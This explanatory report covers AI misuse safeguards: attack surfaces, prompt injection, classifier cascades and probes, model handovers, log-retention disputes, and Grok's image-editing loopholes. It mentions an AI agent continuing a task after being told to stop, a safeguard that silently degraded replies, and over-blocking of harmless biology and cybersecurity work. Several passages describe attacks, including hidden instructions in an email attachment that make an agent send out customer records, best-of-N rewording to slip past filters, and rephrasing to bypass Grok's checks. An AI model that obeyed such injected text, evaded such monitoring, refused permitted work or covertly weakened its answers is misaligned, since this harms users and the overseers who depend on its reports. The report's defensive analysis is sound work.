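Manadhata and Wing also prove that if one system's attack surface includes all of another's plus something more, and the two systems are otherwise equal, more attacks are possible on the system with the larger surface. The result is weaker than it sounds because they count any sequence of events in which data enters or leaves as a potential attack. It doesn't show how many people will use the extra way in. To find that out, Marlow would need to know how much of its harmful traffic goes through each surface, which also determines how much protection its checks give overall.

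The theorem does capture the tendency of new features to enlarge the surface. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing scored three successive versions of a component made by the business-software company SAP at 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. In the third version, SAP had restricted one public interface to internal use, which lowered the score, but the new features raised it by more.

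Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an AI agent's surface grows with the product, rather than the sum, of its additions, such as tools, memory and links to other agents. Marlow isn't an agent, but its parts combine too. If it has 3,000 adapters and 2,000 saved prompts, its staff could in principle review all 5,000 items, but users can pair them in 6 million ways. An adapter that imitates a real person's face may be harmless until someone uses it with a particular saved prompt.

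### When the data is language

Manadhata and Wing were writing about code, and in their model stored data does harm when the method that reads it has a fault, so a programmer can make the data safe by repairing the method. An accusation in a tag can do harm without any such fault, because Marlow's software can store and display every character correctly and still publish a lie about the councillor. The meaning may also be spread across several fields, with a face in the picture, a name in the tags and the accusation in a comment, so that nothing looks wrong when each field is checked separately.

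Language models create a further problem because they can follow instructions in the text they read. Databases once had a similar weakness that let attackers run commands by typing them into ordinary forms. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that programmers can now send the command and the data separately, so the database cannot run the data as a command.

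Language models do not separate instructions from data, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that current defences try to add that distinction. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as "inherently confusable", a system that an attacker can manipulate into misusing its powers. If Marlow used a language model to turn titles and tags into new requests, the model could treat a tag as an instruction.

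Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt security analysis to this problem. They start with a harm and work backwards, listing the goals an attacker would have to achieve and every route to each one. They assume the attacker takes the easiest route to each goal. The whole attack is then as likely as its hardest goal, since the attacker has to achieve them all.

The researchers tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a scenario where it answers a small company's customer email. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to make the agent send out other customers' records. The researchers rated the risk very high, at 9 on their scale. Cutting off network access for the commands the agent ran left the risk at 9, because the agent could still send emails and chat messages. The risk fell to 3 only when they also limited whom the agent could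 email and removed suspicious links from its replies. The chance that the hidden instructions would reach the agent stayed high throughout, because its job was to read customers' email.

By the same reasoning, filling six of Marlow's seven empty rows might not reduce the risk of a particular harm at all if the seventh served an attacker just as well, even though adding up scores would show steady progress. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the easiest-route method can underestimate the danger when several moderately easy routes exist, so they also look at the full surface. They rely on expert judgement for likelihoods and keep their scales coarse to limit its effect.

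*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes a similar table for a whole field of research. Its rows are seven layers of an AI agent, such as memory and tools, and its columns are four timescales, from attacks that work immediately to attacks that build up over many sessions. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, although researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu sorted the 116 papers alone. The table counts only published defences, so companies may have unpublished ones for some of the empty cells.

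### Surfaces that appear over time

Marlow's table describes the site on one day, and the site can change. Howard and colleagues made the same point about Windows, writing that a system that is safe as installed can become as exposed as any other once its owner starts turning features on.

The 32-stage lifecycle model from Batzolis and colleagues helps with this because it includes points in time that a list of fields leaves out. They start a new stage wherever different people can reach the system, different material is exposed, or the means of access changes. This rule gives them 13 stages that they say earlier frameworks merged or omitted.

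Updates are one way into a system. People may examine a model carefully when they first install it, but updates often arrive automatically through a channel they already trust, without anyone reviewing them. On Marlow, a user could upload a harmless adapter, wait for staff to approve it and then replace the file. A review at upload would fill the adapter's empty cell but miss the replacement.

Another is input checking. Batzolis and colleagues separate it from running the model because attackers can work out a filter's rules by sending it test requests. Each refusal gives attackers some information, so Marlow's checks are exit points too.

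The model's last stage is retirement, while the eleven stages described earlier end with removal after a report. A company that stops offering a model may still have its weights on a server, and someone might extract private data from them. Old access keys may still work. Someone else may register the retired model's name, so that software still looking for the old model fetches the new owner's file. If Marlow let people reuse the names of deleted adapters, a saved prompt that called for one could load a stranger's upload.

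The model also has a loop from the end of the pipeline back to the beginning, because developers train on user feedback. If Marlow trained its next model on popular gallery pictures and their tags, a false tag that nobody read this year could affect what that model draws next year.

The model has 53 points to examine, counting its operational and governance categories. Examining them all takes work, so Batzolis and colleagues suggest that organisations start with its four broad layers: data, model, distribution and application. They describe their rule for separating stages as a guide, not a formal procedure.

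## Checks on a single request

Marlow checks the prompt and the finished picture. Large developers add several checks between those two points. Suppose a school's network administrator uploads the source code of its login page to Claude Fable 5. She asks the model to find a flaw and write a short program proving that an outsider could exploit it. She plans to repair the page, but a pupil with the code could send the same request.

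### Before the model answers

The model reads the system instructions before the user's message, and a user can try to persuade it to ignore them. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra followed its instructions 99.99 per cent of the time. In a related test, attackers hid hostile instructions in third-party material, and the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Both tests measure obedience, which doesn't help if the company that built a product never wrote a rule about attack programs.

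A classifier also examines the request. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company chose this method partly so that it could change the list and generate new examples when a new threat appeared.

On Fable 5 and 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An old comment in the administrator's code could therefore trigger a block even if her own message is harmless.

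For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit.

| Group | Example | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing a program that exploits a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
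| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow |

The administrator's request probably falls into two groups, low-risk for finding the flaw and high-risk for the program.

Each classifier also covers a limited subject. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so a scam email would need a different check.

### The model's own refusal

If the classifier lets the request through, the model can still refuse it. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent, about a fifth of Sol's 41 per cent.

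These percentages don't show how often harmful answers reach users. For the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that protect the finished product. It also took the prompts in its fixed test sets from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. To find out whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data.

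Refusal training can also make a model turn down harmless requests. OpenAI's biology tests score both kinds of error, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Biology requests | What OpenAI scored | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | No needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

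If the scores are shares of responses, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7 per cent with Sol to 0.2 per cent with Astra, while needless refusals rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. In OpenAI's more general tests, Astra did better than Sol on both measures.

The model can help with part of a request. OpenAI grades many answers on whether they stay within its policies, so a safe partial answer passes. The administrator might get an explanation of the flaw and a corrected login page, but not the program that exploits the flaw.

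OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. In this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, its layers calculate long lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers, or activations, carry information about what the model is reading and writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to detect harmful exchanges from them:

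p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one point in the text, W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. One odd word can briefly push the total up, so the researchers averaged the total over 16 tokens during training.

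The probe adds very little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small model used as the classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold where the probe would refuse 0.1 per cent of the ordinary chats in a public collection, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model.

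### The check on the output

Anthropic's earlier output classifier checked each answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this, because some answers look innocent without the question. They replaced that classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the question and answer together while the model is still generating the answer.

Paid testers then tried to find serious bypasses, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate but needed about 50 per cent more computing.

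OpenAI found that its check on images caught 76.9 per cent of the rule-breaking pictures made in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, while its check on prompts caught 47.8 per cent. The prompt check was still useful because it caught 49 of the 464 rule-breaking pictures that the image check missed.

The share of requests that the checks block depends on the subject. When OpenAI tested Sunburst, one of the models behind Images 2.5, with hostile prompts about politics, 90.4 per cent produced a safe picture and the checks blocked another 9.2 per cent. With sexual prompts, only 10.4 per cent produced a safe picture and the checks blocked 89.1 per cent. The weakest category was wrongdoing, violent or otherwise, where 2.86 per cent of prompts produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that some categories had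 few examples. It has since published a separate system card for Images 2.6.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest way to handle a flagged request is to block it. With Fable 5, Anthropic usually sends it to a less capable model instead. Requests about attacking software go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or chemistry go to Opus 5.

In Anthropic's own apps, the handover happens in the same conversation. The administrator would see a notice that the model had changed, and a label on the answer would show which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until she switches back, which may trigger the same check again because her original request is still in the conversation. If she turns off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Opus has its own safeguards, so it might also refuse to write her program.

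The handover gives an honest user some help while denying an attacker the more capable model's dangerous abilities, so it works only if the replacement lacks those abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions that Fable 5 hands over, and it can also take over from Opus 5.5, which has similar biology classifiers because it is more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one exception, in which Anthropic blocks a request outright because it tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5.

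On the API, customers have to set up the handover themselves. Without it, their software receives a response with the web's standard success code and a field indicating a refusal. A program that checks only that code could treat the request as completed. Anthropic explains in its developer guide that another field identifies the classifier responsible, so customers can tell a classifier's block from the model's own decision to decline.

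This difference also affected published test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that many evaluators reached Fable 5 through the API and got refusals, so they had to either count those tasks as failures or let Opus 4.8 answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a handover on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index.

A developer can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Fable 5 launched with such a safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible handover. Users can't report a mistaken intervention they don't know about,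 so the developer also loses evidence of false alarms.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a check catches 95 per cent of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Out of a million requests, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

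Only about 1 flag in 54 is correct, even though the check makes few mistakes on either harmful or harmless requests. Harmless requests are so much more common that the half a per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber all the harmful ones.

The same check's flags are right much more often where harm is more common. Among accounts where 1 request in 100 is harmful, a million requests would produce 9,500 true flags and 4,950 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be right. This supports stricter treatment of accounts that have already raised concerns, as in Astra's second setting.

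To predict how many flags will be wrong, a developer needs the false alarm rate on everyday requests and an estimate of how rare harmful ones are. That estimate is hard to make because nobody knows how many harmful requests the checks missed.

### Cheap checks first

The first check's 5,000 false alarms matter much less if it only selects requests for closer examination. Suppose a second, more careful check examines the 5,095 flagged requests, catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. About 90 true flags and 250 false ones would remain. Even if the second check cost 100 times as much per request, it would add only about half the cost of running the first check on everything. The real result might be worse, because the harmless requests that the first check wrongly flags are likely to be the hardest to judge.

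Cunningham and colleagues built systems of this kind for Anthropic. They compared four designs, all for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
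| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, but it processed all the traffic, while the larger one processed only about 10 per cent. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that expense. Some of the third design's savings also came from newer models and more efficient software.

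The researchers ran the fourth design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The original 2025 version had refused 0.38 per cent and added 23 per cent to computing costs.

At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a million requests would produce 500 refusals. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the million would include only 100 harmful requests, so at least 400 of the refusals would be false alarms, though that is far fewer than 5,000.

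There is less evidence on bypasses than on cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth design and found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, so a second would have doubled the rate. No paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third design, but experts outside the paid programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI similarly uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its safety reasoning model examines, because the model is too slow to assess everything, according to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. In some cases the model runs without holding up the response, so the user doesn't have to wait, but OpenAI may have to step in after an answer has begun to appear.

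Developers sometimes apply compute-heavy checks widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's misalignment monitor runs on all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

### Complaints of over-blocking

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a larger "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers than it had used for any earlier model. The margin consists of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. It makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also means that some jailbreaks achieve little, because they unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin.

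In the example above, the check misses only 5 harmful requests in a million. If a stricter setting doubled the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, the check would block about 5,000 more harmless requests to catch at most 5 more harmful ones. That may be reasonable if a single miss could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much harder to justify if the worst outcome is an embarrassing picture.

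This particularly affected biology users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The software engineer Osmani complained that Fable had handed off harmless work, including a statistics calculator for clinical trial data.

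In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology handovers fell by about 85 per cent. Fable could now help people with laboratory results and symptoms, but it still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research. The company found that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Its announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier now misses more of them.

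Published figures on over-blocking are hard to compare. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no handover in more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests handed over could be much smaller than the share of sessions. The 8 per cent that Artificial Analysis recorded refers to test tasks, which are unlike everyday use. Neither figure separates false alarms from correct flags.

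Users can also be charged for a harmless request that a classifier blocks by mistake. As of September, Anthropic charged for some requests that its biology classifiers blocked before the model had written anything, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifiers blocked at the same point. It said that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates.

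### What these checks do not read

The checks run on the administrator's message, her file and the model's answer, but not on text that never enters or leaves the model, such as a tag that appears only on one of Marlow's pages.

A check on one request also cannot connect it with others. Someone could ask about the login page on Monday, then use another account on Thursday to ask for help with a program that sends unusual input to web forms. OpenAI warns that users can spread individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products and combine them into something harmful. A developer needs records of earlier requests to detect this.

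These checks also cannot track what happens to an answer after the user receives it. If Opus 4.8 wrote the administrator's program, she could run it on a test copy of the school's website, but a pupil who found the file on her computer could also run it against another school.

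## Checks that depend on keeping records

A check that examines each request and then discards it can't connect related requests, however accurate it is. For example, three people in the same office might ask a chatbot for help one afternoon. One wants a nut-free cake recipe for 30 people, another asks how to dim the lights in a meeting room, and the third needs a believable excuse to keep a colleague in the building until six. The requests suggest a surprise party only when they are considered together.

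### Patterns across requests

A cyberattack can be just as hard to recognise from its parts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

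Other patterns come from repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

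If an attacker sends 300 nearly identical prompts from one account, a check that stops 99 attempts in 100 will probably let at least one through. But that many similar prompts from one account are easy to spot in a log.

Sometimes the only sign of misuse is a change in behaviour. If someone suddenly starts using an accounts department's access key to ask about network intrusion at three in the morning, the key may have been stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An AI agent can also cause harm without an attacker, for example by continuing a task after its user has told it to stop. A monitor can detect this only if it has a record of the user's instruction.

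Records can help honest users too. If the school's network administrator has spent months repairing her website with the model's help, that history makes her request for an attack program look less suspicious.

### From a stored request to a suspended account

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Software does most of the searching, and people may examine what it flags. Under rules Anthropic introduced in June 2026, its employees cannot read business customers' stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

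An account's history can also reduce the problem of false alarms. In the earlier example, a check catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. If each user sends 200 requests a month, an honest user would average one flag, while someone whose 200 requests included 20 harmful ones would get about 20. If false alarms were random, fewer than one honest user in 10 million would reach 10 flags in a month. A running count of flags is the simplest kind of risk rating for an account.

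False alarms cluster around certain jobs. An administrator might trigger the cybersecurity check every working day, and simply counting those alerts would make her look like an attacker. A reviewer who reads her conversations can correct the mistake.

Counting flags doesn't require the text of the requests. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to store. But neither the surprise party nor an attack made up of harmless-looking parts would produce flags to count. Software has to read the requests together to find those.

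A company can respond to a suspicious account in stages. AWS may email a Bedrock customer to ask how it is using the service, and can suspend access if the customer does not answer. OpenAI can exclude particular models from a customer's privacy arrangement when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. After giving written notice, it may store and read requests to those models that its classifiers flag, which it calls Safety Retention.

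A banned user may open another account. This is partly why threat reports are useful, since other companies can learn from them which methods to look for.

The storage period limits what these checks can find. If someone asks for one part of a plan in March and another in June, a 30-day log never holds both requests, unless a check flagged the first and the company kept it longer.

### The dispute over zero data retention

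Zero data retention is an agreement that a company will not store prompts and outputs after processing a request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes it as the arrangement most regulated buyers wanted. It protects them well because nobody can steal or subpoena text that no longer exists. These agreements have exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps suspect images for human review because US law requires it to report apparent CSAM.

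On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic defines them as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first, and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions followed. The policy requires prompts and outputs to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. They are then deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them.

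Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that the rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. They could keep zero retention by staying with older models. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans saw no change because the company already stored their conversations.

According to InfoQ, the original requirement to share data with Anthropic meant that regulated companies on Amazon Bedrock had to amend contracts, update their lists of data processors and reconsider the legal basis for each use. One person who handled health data said their organisation had an agreement with AWS, as US law requires, but none with Anthropic. Chris Farris of the security research company Securosis wrote of Bedrock, "The broker is now a passthrough." Farris worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from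 Anthropic, and complained that AWS had given security teams no advance notice.

Anthropic replied that it would use the data only for safety and not to train new models. It also argued that it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Forrester raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matched one in a voluntary White House framework. That framework is about sharing models with the government before release, so the match is weak evidence that officials would see customers' prompts.

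On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The next day, Anthropic staff member Sholto Douglas appeared to confirm that Anthropic was preparing something similar, The Stack reported.

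Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. It acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required data storage. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

### Who holds the data and who gets the alert

The table compares four arrangements. The column for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards assumes the customer has turned on all three optional parts: its own storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review.

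| | 30-day rule on Anthropic's own platform | AWS review on Bedrock | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic | AWS | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer, or OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, or an eligible customer that chooses to | AWS | Customer | Customer |
| What the software reads | Stored prompts and outputs | Stored prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs from a recent period | Related prompts and outputs |
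| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | AWS | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets its type and severity |
| Who can read the flagged text | A few Anthropic reviewers | AWS reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| Who can act on the alert | Anthropic | AWS | Customer | Customer and OpenAI |

AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock customers must choose a mode that permits AWS review before they can use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. Bedrock rejects requests to these models from accounts set to zero retention. Choosing the review mode does not cause AWS to store traffic to models that don't require it, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

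AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it stores only what a classifier has flagged. Storing less is better for privacy, but software that searches only flagged requests will miss a pattern across unflagged ones, such as the three requests about the party.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the software creates a Safety Case when it finds a suspicious pattern. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own cloud storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own records. On Bedrock and on Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment.

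Customer-held keys prevent the provider's staff from reading the text, but software still has to decrypt it to look for misuse. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a key that stays in the customer's cloud account, where the customer can see an audit log of each time Anthropic uses it. The log alone does not prove what the software did with the text afterwards.

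Confidential computing and remote attestation, two techniques that OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, can provide stronger evidence. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to inspect. Remote attestation lets the customer verify which software is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer may need to change its monitor quickly when a new attack appears, and the customer then has to decide whether to trust the new version.

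### When the customer is the source of misuse

Sending alerts to the customer works well if one of its employees is the problem. If someone at a bank tries to build an attack tool, the bank's security team can find out who is using the account, ask what they are doing and cut off their access. Anthropic would know much less about that person. The bank also has good reason to act if an AI agent breaks into one of the bank's databases.

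Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for signs of stolen credentials, and what the customer can do about them depends on what the thief took. If the thief has only a key for sending requests, the security team can cancel it, but a thief who also controls the company's cloud account might be able to delete the stored conversations and the Safety Case. Even an intact alert is of little use if it arrives on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday. Help Net Security pointed out that regulated companies now have to find staff to handle these alerts.

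Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and tells Anthropic what it finds. If the customer is a front company for an attacker, it could ignore the alert or say that nothing was wrong, and Anthropic's September announcement includes no procedure for either case. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which makes a front company less likely. Its real-time classifiers also still check every request, but Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because those checks cannot detect every kind of misuse.

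OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer because OpenAI also receives a limited signal and can decide whether to restrict the account. However, its staff must decide without reading the conversation. A customer who objects can choose to show OpenAI the text. A guilty customer would probably refuse, but so might a law firm that has to protect a client's secrets, so OpenAI could infer little from a refusal.

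An attacker might also use several customers' accounts. If someone stole access keys from 20 companies and sent a few requests through each, every company's records might look normal. Both developers give misuse spread across accounts as a reason for their systems, but neither says in its announcement whether the software compares different customers' records.

The developer also learns less from attacks. When Anthropic's reviewers find a new jailbreak in a stored conversation, the company can improve its classifiers for everyone. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its staff cannot read the conversations or use them to train classifiers, so Anthropic's ability to use an attack on one bank to protect others may depend on how much that bank reports.

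### Whose privacy improves

Regulated companies have a strong case for keeping control of their data. Rules often limit who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information, and a company's own reviewers may already have the necessary clearance. Anthropic's announcement quotes Wells Fargo as saying that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". The quotation shows that a large regulated company finds the arrangement acceptable, although the bank helped shape the system and Anthropic chose the quotation. It doesn't show how well the monitoring detects misuse.

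Employees gain less than their employers because, if software flags an employee's conversation, the employer's security team can read it, even though Anthropic's staff cannot. Many companies already monitor staff for insider threats, and Anthropic reports that these companies want help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

Private Safety Processing does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, and zero data retention never did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone who asks about an illness on a personal plan therefore has weaker protection against the developer's staff reading the question than a bank employee who asks it at work.

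### Progress by December 2026

Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform (including the version sold through AWS), Bedrock and Google Cloud. The September plan also included Microsoft Foundry, but the beta opened without support for it.

The temporary arrangement created a gap in monitoring by letting eligible customers use Fable from September without the stored records that Anthropic had considered necessary in June. Anthropic limited this mainly to companies' internal applications, where a business should know who its users are, and kept the right to withdraw the arrangement after misuse. AWS set 31 December as the end date for these customers on Bedrock. It will then keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

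OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September. By November, its developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers that set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. It also described Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention by making a model ineligible for zero data retention.

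Neither company's announcement included a miss rate or a false alarm rate for the new monitoring, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two systems with each other or with the 30-day rule.

OpenAI's new Private Retention and Safety Retention arrangements cover three of its API interfaces, but not the separate ones for generating and editing images. Those image interfaces do allow ordinary zero data retention, so a portrait app with that agreement can use Images 2.5 without OpenAI storing its prompts or pictures, even if the app sends end-user identifiers. OpenAI still checks each request, but only the app company could notice that one user had asked for compromising pictures of five councillors in a week, and it would need its own records to do so.

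## One model behind several interfaces: Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. Together, the two companies controlled every stage from training the model to removing posts on X. When users began using Grok to undress real people in images around New Year 2026, X first limited one route to the image editor and left the others open.

### Five routes to the same editor

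The most visible way to edit images with Grok was through its account on X. A user could ask the account for an edit in a reply under someone's photograph, and it would post the edited picture publicly. X's mobile app also offered editing in a menu that appeared when a user pressed and held an image. By 26 December 2025, X had added an edit button to its website. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), the button was easier to notice than the menu, so more people were likely to use it. xAI also ran a separate Grok app and the website Grok.com.

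On 9 January, the Grok account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that day that the separate app still made images for nonsubscribers. Free users could also still edit images on X's desktop site and through the menu in its mobile app, according to Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*.

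X's safety team announced further limits on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Only subscribers could use the account to create or edit other pictures. X would also geoblock requests to generate pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, refusing them from users in places where such images are illegal. According to the statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), this block would apply to images generated "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".

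| Interface | Late December 2025 | From 9 January 2026 | From 14 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply to the Grok account | Free, with daily limits | Subscribers only | Subscribers only; no edits putting real people in revealing clothing; geoblock |
| Edit button on X's website | Open | Open to free users | Geoblock, if the button counts as "Grok in X" |
| Press-and-hold menu in X's app | Open | Open to free users | Geoblock, if the menu counts as "Grok in X" |
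| Separate Grok app | Open | Open to free users | No new rule announced |
| Grok.com | Open | No new rule announced | No new rule announced |

### What testers found

The day after the statement, free users could still alter photographs with X's edit button, as Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, told Wired that Grok.com could still produce nudity that Grok on X would not. He had also uploaded a picture of a person to Grok.com and received a version showing the person in a bikini.

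In Britain, where the geoblock applied, reporters from The Verge could still use free X and Grok accounts to undress real women in pictures, according to TechSpot. Often they only had to rephrase the request, which suggests that some of the interfaces had a check that was easy to get past. A few attempts by reporters can show that such requests can succeed, but not how often they do.

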